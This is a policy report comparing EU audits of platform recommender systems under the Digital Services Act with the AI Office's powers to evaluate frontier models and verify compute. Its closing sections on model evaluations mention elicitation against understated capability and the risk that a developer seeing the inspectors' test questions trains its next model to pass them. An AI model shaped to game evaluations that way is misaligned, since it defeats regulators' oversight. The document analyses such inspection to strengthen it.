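# Platform algorithm audits as a precedent for inspecting frontier AI models and compute

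## What are platform algorithm audits, and what would they be a precedent for?

A platform algorithm audit tests how a deployed recommender, search, advertising or moderation system behaves, and whether that behaviour meets the operator's legal duties. Such audits have been part of ordinary supervision in the European Union since 2023, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had the power to compel evaluations of the most advanced AI models. There are also proposals to verify how the owners of large stocks of AI chips use them. Evaluating AI models and verifying chip use are both newer tasks than auditing platforms, so platform audits are an obvious source of experience.

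### Recommender and moderation systems

A recommender system determines what a user sees and in what order. The DSA's definition covers any fully or partly automated system that suggests information to users or ranks it, including search results. In a typical social media or video feed, software first narrows millions of items down to a few hundred or thousand candidates. A machine-learned model then predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, watch it to the end, share it or complain about it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each item, and puts the items with the highest totals at the top of the feed. Much of the public worry about feeds can be traced to these weights. If a company raises the weight on sharing, material that provokes people into sharing moves up in everyone's feed at once, and nobody outside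 the company sees the change.

Moderation systems use automated classifiers and human reviewers to look for material that breaks the law or the platform's own rules, and the platform then restricts what they find. The text of the DSA from the Council of the European Union (2022) lists the restrictions a platform may impose: removing an item, blocking access to it, demoting it, cutting off payments for it, or suspending the account behind it. In most cases the platform must give the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means in the decision, and it may not decide appeals by automated means alone. Because demotion is a moderation decision that takes effect through the ranking system, an auditor can seldom examine one system without the other.

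### What the DSA requires of the largest platforms

The heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly one resident in ten. The European Commission designates them as very large online platforms or, for search, very large online search engines. Its list of designated services had 28 current entries on 6 November 2026. They range from YouTube, with a reported 416.6 million monthly users, to services just above the threshold, such as the games platform Roblox, with 46.6 million. The list also includes marketplaces, app stores, a map service, pornography sites and Wikipedia.

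Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires each of these companies to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service, including its algorithms. Systemic risks are society-wide harms, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, fundamental rights, children or public health. The company must assess them at least once a year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. It must then reduce the risks it has found. The company does all of this itself, subject to several outside checks set by the DSA.

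The most formal of them is the yearly independent audit under Article 37. The platform chooses and pays an auditing firm, which gives an opinion on whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA and any codes of conduct it has signed. The European Commission set the rules for these audits in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). An auditor must not have sold the platform consultancy on the matters under audit. The platform must give the auditor access to its documents, databases, algorithmic systems and test environments, and make staff available to explain how they work. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with a "reasonable" level of assurance, a term from financial auditing that means high but not absolute confidence. The audit criteria build on compliance benchmarks that the platform itself supplies,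 although the auditor may comment on their quality. The report goes to the Commission and the national regulator, and a version of it becomes public.

Separately, Article 40 requires platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems when the Commission or the national regulator asks, according to the text in *Art. 40 DSA*, an online edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The national regulator can also vet outside researchers and then require platforms to give them data for studying systemic risks.

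The Commission can also open investigations itself. An investigation usually begins with a request for information and may go on to formal proceedings, preliminary findings and then either binding commitments from the company or a fine. The case against X, formerly Twitter, took just over two years to reach a fine. According to the Commission's list, it first requested information in October 2023, opened proceedings that December, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. During that time it also ordered X to retain documents and asked for access to its programming interfaces, through which outside software can query the platform.

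Supervisory tasks alone took about 138 full-time equivalents and €42.56 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The platforms cover that cost through an annual fee. Several, including Meta, TikTok, Google and Amazon, have gone to court over the fee decisions.

### ECAT, the technical unit

The European Commission launched the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in April 2023 to provide the technical expertise its lawyers and policy officers need to examine ranking systems. ECAT is part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and has staff in Seville, Ispra and Brussels. According to the Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), its work includes "algorithmic system inspections", technical tests, advice on data access and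 longer-term research into how algorithms affect society. ECAT has no enforcement powers of its own. When it opened, the Commission said it would analyse the platforms' reports and risk assessments, and inspect their systems whenever the Commission required it, as IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023) reported.

Job advertisements are the easiest place to learn what an inspection involves. In a 2026 vacancy notice, the Joint Research Centre sought people to design experiments that measure a platform's risks and the effect of its countermeasures, to request and analyse technical information from the companies, and to produce evidence that can be used in infringement cases. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the Digital Services Act Enforcement Team* (2025) describes ECAT as "fully embedded" in that team and advertises ECAT jobs for people with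 skills in digital forensics, reverse engineering and building test environments. An inspector might set up test accounts with different ages and interests, log what the feed shows each one, and compare the logs with the company's documents and its engineers' explanations. The details of real inspections mostly stay confidential because they are used in open investigations.

ECAT is small. SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation* gave its planned size at launch as 30 to 40 people, and FedScoop's *Europe’s fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges* reported 35 full-time staff at the time of a visit in late 2024. That figure is two years old and the DSA team around ECAT has grown since, so it indicates only the order of magnitude of the current headcount.

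### The first target: a frontier model before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions or run a customer service desk, and that other firms can build products on it. The EU regulates general-purpose models under a different law, the AI Act of 2024. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

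A model usually qualifies for that class through its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model belongs in the class once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A chip sustaining a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need just under twelve days. This threshold is a proxy for capability. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reported that only a handful of companies developed models in this class.

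A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Advance notice is feasible because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing resources beforehand, according to Recital 112 of the Act, in the edition by Hannes Snellman. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to request access to a model for evaluation, demand measures against risks, and fine providers.

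A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers might ask the model to find exploitable flaws in software, or let it work as an agent on a closed network and record each step. They also have to work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and sometimes further training to bring out the model's full capability, because a poor score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Applying the platform precedent here would mean asking for such tests, with an outside inspector involved, before the model is released to the public.

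ChatGPT now falls under both the DSA and the AI Act, but the object of inspection differs. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, which Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, called a first for an AI chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in answer to a query. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The DSA applies to the service, which some 159 million Europeans use each month, while the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the underlying models. OpenAI may be training the next of these models long before anyone uses it.

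### The second target: the use of computing power

Compute verification means checking how many AI chips exist, where they are, and what their owners use them for. For instance, an inspector would want to know whether a data centre is training a new model or only running existing ones for customers, and how large any training run is.

Such checks could support a domestic law. The AI Act's threshold already depends on a count of operations, but the provider counts them and reports the total. Verification would let somebody else check it. The checks could also support an international agreement. If governments promised to keep training runs below a certain size, or to train the largest models only under agreed safeguards, each would need some assurance that the others were complying. Under such an agreement, the party with something to hide may be a state, or a company that a state protects.

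| Object of inspection | What inspectors examine | When | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed platform system | Rankings, moderation decisions and advertising; the company's risk assessment and controls | In operation, with a yearly audit; a risk assessment also precedes critical new functions | Outside auditors, vetted researchers, the Commission with ECAT |
| Unreleased frontier model | Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | During or after training, before release | The developer and testers it invites; the AI Office, within the limits of its powers |
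| Computing facility | Number, location and workload of AI chips | Before, during and after large training runs | In the proposals, a national authority or a treaty body |

### Why the precedent attracts people

Platform audits are an appealing precedent partly because the team that enforces the DSA and the AI Office both sit in the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, DG CONNECT, so they can easily share lessons about hiring, evidence and procedure. The DSA and the AI Act also have similar structures. Each uses a numerical threshold to single out a small group of companies (45 million users in the DSA, 10^25 operations in the AI Act), requires them to assess systemic risks themselves, and gives the Commission powers to check compliance and impose penalties. Officials who have reviewed platforms' risk assessments would find the AI Act's paperwork familiar.

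The technical staff overlap as well. ECAT told FedScoop that its research had supported the foundations of the AI Act and that it was contributing to the technical standards under it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* names ECAT, alongside the member states, as represented on the AI Board, which advises on how to apply the Act. The Joint Research Centre's 2026 vacancy notice lists generative and agentic AI among the systems that ECAT's specialists should know. An existing unit that has worked on real investigations is valuable to a regulator that has to compete with AI companies for engineers.

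The argument for inspecting compute goes further and draws on nuclear safeguards. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, European Commission inspectors check the accounts that EU operators keep of their civil nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects worldwide, works with this regional system and takes its findings into account, but keeps the right to make its own measurements. A European body with technical staff could play a similar role between AI companies and an international inspectorate. It would know the facilities, hold the confidential details and pass on only what a treaty required. No such international inspectorate for AI exists yet, though the AI Office's published tasks already include supporting "the development and implementation of international agreements on AI".

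## How well have audits of platform algorithms worked?

Outside researchers have shown that they can measure how a recommender system behaves without seeing its code. The yearly audits the DSA requires have achieved much less. In the first round, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had followed their own procedures, and seldom tested the ranking systems themselves. The Commission's investigations have led to large fines, but those were for poor transparency and illegal products. Its case about the "rabbit holes" in TikTok's feed, which concerns ranking most directly, had reached only preliminary findings by early December 2026.

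### Four ways to study a platform's algorithm

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, which includes ECAT, reviewed the methods a DSA auditor or inspector could use (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025, *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*). They collected 300 studies, selected 40 to read in full, and sorted the methods into four designs by purpose.

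A risk-uncovering study looks for a harm that nobody has yet described, and usually starts when users notice something odd. For example, Booking.com users who suspected that the site inflated low review scores tested this by submitting different scores. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg studied TikTok more systematically, using automated accounts and interviews. They reported that the feed seemed to lead children and teenagers into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar and potentially harmful videos.

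Reverse engineering means working out how a system turns inputs into outputs by changing one input at a time and recording what happens. Partial inside knowledge helps the researcher focus on a particular stage of the process. In one such study, Andreou and colleagues ran their own advertising campaigns on Facebook, so they knew the targeting criteria and could compare them with the explanations Facebook gave users.

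An interface design study examines the screen that users see and relies mostly on expert judgement and interviews. Munn and colleagues studied YouTube's comment section, where a downvote did not cancel an upvote and the comments with the most engagement rose to the top. They concluded that this design rewarded provocation, because a comment that annoyed people could still become more prominent.

Finally, a risk-measuring study quantifies a harm that others have already identified. Jiang and colleagues tested whether YouTube moderated comments with a partisan bias by comparing moderation under left-leaning and right-leaning videos. They accounted for hate speech and engagement, because a gap in removals might only reflect differences in how abusive the comments were.

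The designs work best in sequence. A researcher who measures a risk before learning which signals drive the system may vary the wrong input and mistakenly conclude that the system is harmless.

### Testing a feed with simulated accounts

Many outside audits use simulated accounts, which researchers call sock puppets. A script or a researcher logs in to the account, follows a plan for what to watch, like or search for, and records what the platform shows.

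A 2022 study of TikTok by Boeker and Urman, which Panigutti and colleagues use as an example, followed this procedure. Boeker and Urman tested which user characteristics and actions most affect the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. They set up pairs of automated accounts that differed only in the factor under test, such as language, location or how the account engaged with videos, and compared the posts that TikTok recommended to each. Even identical accounts see somewhat different videos, so an experiment like this needs a baseline, for instance accounts that do not interact at all, to show how much of the difference is noise. Of the actions tested, following other accounts influenced the recommendations most.

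Tests like this can expose errors in what a company tells its users. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations to learn how the system works would have reached wrong conclusions.

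Solarova and colleagues want DSA auditors to adopt the method, and sketch a test of the DSA's ban on profiling minors for advertising. One group of simulated users would be aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests. Each account would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The researchers would then count the advertisements that matched each account's interests, and infer that the platform was profiling minors if the younger group's count was not significantly lower. That rule needs tightening before a regulator could rely on it. With too few accounts, the test could miss a real difference between the groups, and the platform would fail because the sample was small. The platform may also choose a gaming advertisement because it appears next to a gaming video, rather than because of the viewer's profile.

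The method has practical limits too. Researchers have to build separate software for each platform and adjust it for each question. Scripts cover a small part of what real users do and imitate it crudely. Platforms' terms of service often restrict automated accounts, and other teams often fail to reproduce published results. The systems also change quickly: some of the TikTok explanations the researchers studied had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper. Auditors under the DSA could avoid several of these problems, because the platform must give them access to its data and test environments.

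### What the mandatory audits tested

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, wrote 17 of them, by the count of Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

Holznagel read most of the first DSA audit reports and identified five problems in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (June 2025). Auditors did not assess duties that the Commission was already investigating. They also avoided interpreting the law, did little testing, reviewed the procedure of risk assessments instead of the substance, and declined to judge the algorithms.

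The duties that auditors skipped were often the most important ones. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel found nothing in the DSA that allows such gaps, and noted that EY itself reported full cooperation from Meta, Facebook's owner. The practice followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes all three firms. Albert suspects that the firms' underlying worry was liability, since a clear opinion could later conflict with the Commission's decision.

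EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to offer legal interpretations. Its report on Facebook therefore repeats the text of each provision as the audit criterion and adds Meta's own definition where one exists. This affected the audit of Article 38 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on this feed after they chose it, so they would have to keep choosing it. EY did not raise the problem, which Holznagel attributes to its failure to work out what an effective choice would require.

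Risk assessments posed a different difficulty. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) treats them as partly a form of internal algorithmic audit, which means the outside auditor is checking another audit. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds the company had used, but apparently did not form its own view of the risks. EY also said it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may not consistently work as intended. KPMG made a similar statement for TikTok, as did Deloitte for LinkedIn. As Holznagel argues, the possibility that an algorithm doesn't work as intended is a reason to test it.

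Solarova and colleagues looked more closely at three duties that call for technical checks. They read the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages, and recorded what the auditor examined and concluded for each duty. These are half of the eight social media services in the first round.

The first duty was the ban on profiling-based advertising to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but it published neither a method nor an error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted users' stated ages. Meta had stopped showing any advertising to users it identified as minors, which simplified the question of profiling but did not address children who give a false age.

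The auditors assessed compliance with the ban on targeting advertisements by sensitive data, such as health or political opinion, in three different ways. EY checked that YouTube's menus did not offer such categories to advertisers. For Meta, EY cited contracts that made the party controlling the data responsible. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords. None of these checks would detect a system that reached the same people indirectly, for example by inferring an illness from the videos they watched.

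The third duty concerns users' control over recommendations, and auditors' methods for checking it can be compared across more platforms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* lists how six companies defined the DSA's terms and how their auditors checked compliance. Article 27 requires "directly and easily accessible" options for changing a recommender system but does not define that phrase.

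| Platform and auditor | Company's definition of accessible options | How the auditor checked the options |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (EY) | Intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points | Questioned management and confirmed that the options were easy to reach |
| YouTube (EY) | None given | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings; inspected documents and code |
| Pinterest (EY) | A pop-up on the homepage, then a short route through the settings | Read model documentation and code |
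| Snapchat (EY) | Visible, and available to all users | Read documentation and code |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Reachable from the main part of the feed; the rest redacted | Inspected the design and operation of the options |
| X (FTI Consulting) | None given | Relied on public and internal documents |

The differences among EY's audits are the most informative, because the same firm applied the same article to four of these companies. Its positive conclusion on Facebook meant that a user could find the control, while its positive conclusion on YouTube meant that the control changed the recommendations. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the YouTube check the most robust of the six, but EY did not report how much the recommendations changed, so a setting with a trivial effect might have passed.

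KPMG was more open about the limits of its audit. It found that TikTok's options worked when it inspected them, but could not confirm that they had worked all year, because it did not have evidence on every change TikTok had made to its recommender systems. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted such limits reached less favourable conclusions, while others accepted unsupported claims as compliance. Four reports are a small sample, and the public versions leave out confidential annexes, so the auditors may have done more than readers can see. Still, readers cannot tell whether a good result means that the platform complied or that the test was undemanding.

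### X and its two auditors

In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting gave an opinion on X's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, even though the Commission was already investigating X, partly over its management of those risks. According to Albert, FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on those duties.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. Under X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, borderline posts stay online but receive less amplification. FTI also criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, without considering that leaving more borderline material online might create risk.

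FTI's audit also had weaknesses. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recorded that FTI cut back its planned testing for parts of the recommender audit because it lacked the necessary experts. The audit's strongest findings were about missing analysis and documents, which an auditor can establish without experimenting on the feed.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

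Nothing published proves that X replaced FTI because of FTI's findings. The DSA does not require a company to keep the same auditor, and other EU audit rules require periodic rotation to protect auditors' independence. But whatever X's motive was, a platform chooses and pays its auditor, so a firm that writes a critical report risks losing the contract, and its competitors can see that too. The platform can also predict which firms will withhold an opinion. Researchers call the result audit capture, meaning that the auditor comes to depend on the company it is supposed to check.

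Payment alone doesn't explain the auditors' caution, since X paid FTI as well. Fear of liability and the lack of agreed standards also encouraged vague conclusions. Of these factors, lawmakers could most directly change who chooses the auditor. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms and publicly funded auditing bodies as neglected alternatives. Platforms already pay for the Commission's inspectors through a supervisory fee but can't choose them. If AI developers selected and paid the evaluators of their own models, those evaluators would face the same incentive as X's auditors.

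### The case for patience, and the second round

Defenders of the audits reply that these are the first attempts under a new law. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticized the audits but considered the early variation foreseeable, because the Commission had given little guidance and platforms and auditors needed room to experiment. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards might suit some platforms badly and become outdated quickly as the systems change.

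The first reports also made some useful facts public. They showed that Facebook interprets "timely" handling of users' complaints as 72 hours. They also showed that it starts to treat a user as a frequent offender after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks the user's access by region for 24 hours. Holznagel thought this threshold surprisingly lenient, a criticism that outsiders could not have made without the audit.

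There is little published evidence that the second round, which appeared in late November 2025, was better. In an early look, Albert found that 17 of the 19 services had kept their auditors, and that X's new report was less informative than its old one on the duties under investigation. He cautioned that a full evaluation would need time. Almost a year later, *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) still described the method for identifying and documenting risks to fundamental rights as underspecified.

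Experience should fix some of these faults. Definitions of "easily accessible" can converge as companies read each other's reports, and auditors can copy the before-and-after comparison that EY used on YouTube. But more time will not stop auditors from refusing to assess some duties, or platforms from replacing a critical auditor, because neither has a reason to change. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, had already warned before the first audit that a lack of concrete guidelines could encourage "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate.

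### What the Commission's own investigations produced

The Commission doesn't depend on the auditors, and its inquiry into X's recommender system went further than any published audit. In January 2025 it requested internal documents about the system and recent changes to it, ordered X to preserve documents on future changes, and asked for access to some of X's programming interfaces. Outside researchers struggle to study a system that X keeps changing, and the order preserves evidence about it. The interfaces let inspectors collect data on a scale that researchers can't easily match with simulated accounts.

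The Commission then fined X €120 million in December 2025 because anyone could buy the blue checkmark, although it appeared to certify a user's identity, because X's archive of advertisements was inadequate, and because X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. An inspector can establish all of this from the interface, the archive and the company's terms. None of it concerned how X ranks posts. When the Commission issued the fine, it had not yet resolved the question of systemic risk, which includes the recommender system, and a separate inquiry into X's chatbot Grok has since opened.

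In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct the infringements, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X has challenged the fine in court, and the United States announced that it would join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Two larger fines followed in 2026, both against online marketplaces. In May the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess adequately how illegal products on its site could harm consumers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). In July it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). None of the three fines, as reported, rests on a technical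 finding about how a recommender system behaves. The plan that the Commission accepted from Temu in October, after the fine, does require the company to examine whether its recommender systems increase the spread of illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

The Commission has come closer in its cases about addictive design. In February 2026 it raised concerns about TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations. In July it objected to similar features on Instagram and Facebook, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported. On 6 November it issued preliminary findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*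 names videos about sadness, isolation and body image as cases where this repetition can do harm. TikTok disputes the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

Journalists tested TikTok's feed with automated accounts as early as 2021. KPMG, the company's auditor, gave no opinion on the relevant duties in the first round of audits because the Commission was investigating TikTok's compliance with them. The Commission now alleges that TikTok failed to assess the risk adequately and to reduce it effectively. It can support the charge of inadequate assessment largely from the company's own documents, without proving how many users were harmed.

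Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's 2025 risk report has several gaps of this kind. TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure can harm well-being even when each video complies with its rules. But it gives a single set of ratings to a broad category of "online engagement risks" and says little about what the feed shows after a first sad or weight-related video. Its main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but the report doesn't specify how much repetition the software allows. TikTok justifies its "medium" rating for the remaining risk by pointing to its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The safeguard deals with videos that TikTok allows, so, as Isola observes, the number of removals can't show whether a user still receives one video after another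 on the same theme.

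## What may the EU's AI Office demand, compared with the Commission's powers over platforms?

The AI Office can demand closer access to an AI model than the DSA explicitly provides for any platform algorithm. This can include access to the model's weights, its learned numbers. Most of the Office's other powers over models are weaker than the Commission's powers over platforms. The Office cannot enter a developer's premises to investigate a model, order the developer to preserve documents about it, or demand answers from other companies that know about it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Office can act before a model reaches the market.

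The AI Act divides enforcement between the member states and the Commission, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls hybrid. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are finished products such as recruitment tools. The Commission alone, through its AI Office, supervises the general-purpose models on which many of those products run.

### The two sets of powers side by side

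| Power | Very large platforms (DSA) | General-purpose AI models (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | The platform, its auditors, and other businesses or professionals who may know about a suspected infringement (Article 67) | The model's provider only (Article 91) |
| Access to the technology | Databases and algorithms, with explanations, to monitor compliance (Article 72) | The model itself, for an evaluation on one of two grounds (Article 92) |
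| Inspection of premises | Entry, copying, sealing and questioning of staff (Article 69) | None |
| Preservation of documents | By order of the Commission (Article 72) | No express power |
| Interim measures | During proceedings, if users risk serious damage (Article 70) | Before proceedings, including keeping a model off the market (Implementing Regulation 2026/1755) |
| Outside experts | Experts and auditors whom the Commission appoints, besides the yearly audit (Articles 72 and 37) | Experts whom the Commission appoints; no yearly outside audit (Article 92) |
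| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover; 1% for obstructing an inspection (Article 74) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access (Article 101) |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily turnover (Article 76) | No rate or express power |

The Commission can question many more parties in a platform case than the AI Office can when it examines a model. Article 67 of the DSA, in the text from the Council of the European Union, covers the platform, the firm that audits it, and any other business or professional who may reasonably know about a suspected infringement. The Commission can send them a simple request, which risks a fine only if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, or adopt a decision that compels a reply. *Article 91* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers only the provider of the model,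 so the AI Office has no equivalent right to question the cloud company whose computers run the model or an outside laboratory that tested it for dangerous abilities.

The DSA also allows more continuous supervision. Article 72, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission order a platform to open its databases and algorithms and explain them, simply to monitor compliance. The Commission can also order the platform to keep documents, as it did with X in January 2025. The AI Office can ask a developer for explanations as part of an information request, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't allow it to order the developer to keep its records.

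*Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, caps fines at 3% of turnover, half the DSA's percentage. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, against €1.2 billion under the DSA. The AI Office can, however, fine obstruction more heavily, since a developer that refuses access to a model risks the same 3%, while a platform that resists an inspection risks 1%. The Office's main handicap is the lack of a daily penalty. Article 101 mentions periodic payments when explaining how to set a fine, but it neither grants a power to impose them nor fixes a rate. A developer could therefore stall until the Office has completed the whole procedure for a fine, whereas the DSA lets the Commission penalise a platform for each day of delay.

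The AI Act gives the Commission stronger remedies than the DSA does. The Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Under the DSA, blocking a service is a last resort, and the national regulator must go to court to do it.

The AI Act also has no counterpart to the DSA's yearly audit. The Office therefore avoids the problem of audit capture, but no outsider routinely checks what developers report about themselves, and the Office has to start any independent test it wants.

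### An evaluation under Article 92, step by step

*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate models on either of two grounds. The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, without first suspecting an infringement or requesting documents. Such an evaluation typically follows a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that supports the Office, but the Office can act without one.

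Under Article 92, the Office must then consult the Board, on which the member states are represented, but does not need the Board's consent.

Before it requests access, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This step is optional, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers as an option where they are not sufficient. The Office had already held such dialogues for a year when those powers took effect in August 2026, and it planned to intensify the dialogues.

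If talks are not enough, the Commission requests access to the model. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusal. Commission staff or outside experts then run the tests.

One of the Commission's remedies depends on the result of an evaluation. *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, lists three measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". The first is compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation. The second is reducing a systemic risk, which the Commission may request only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The third is restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Oddly, Article 93 as worded does not require an evaluation for this third measure, although withdrawing a model is more drastic than improving its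 safeguards. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU measures have to be proportionate. The developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts may then see the Commission's file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each information request, access request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

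None of these rules sets a deadline for the whole evaluation. The Commission fined X almost two years after opening formal DSA proceedings, and X was still running the same service then. A developer may replace a model several times in two years, so an evaluation at that pace could produce findings about a model that hardly anyone still uses.

The Implementing Regulation contains one fast procedure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as preventing a developer from making a model available on the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

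A court might strike down this power to impose interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention such measures, whereas the DSA itself provides for them. The AI Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that a power to block a product is more than an arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request restrictions on a model, so its regulation only lets it use an existing power faster.

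### How far access to a model can extend

Article 92 mentions only access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Implementing Regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, specifies that the Commission may demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It may also demand the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model. Access can include every level that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation does not set that as the upper limit.

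The access decision can specify performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can process in a given time). This matters because a tester limited to a few slow queries may miss an ability that a determined user would find. The developer must also ensure that technical constraints do not materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A developer that opened an interface but kept its normal usage limits could therefore be in breach.

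The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the inspectors' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that can read the test questions learns what the inspectors are looking for and could train its next version to do well on them. Outside researchers who study platforms have a related problem, since a company that recognises their simulated accounts could treat those accounts differently. Without logs, the developer has no record of its own to compare with the inspectors' account if it later disputes a result, so the inspectors need to document every test carefully enough for a court.

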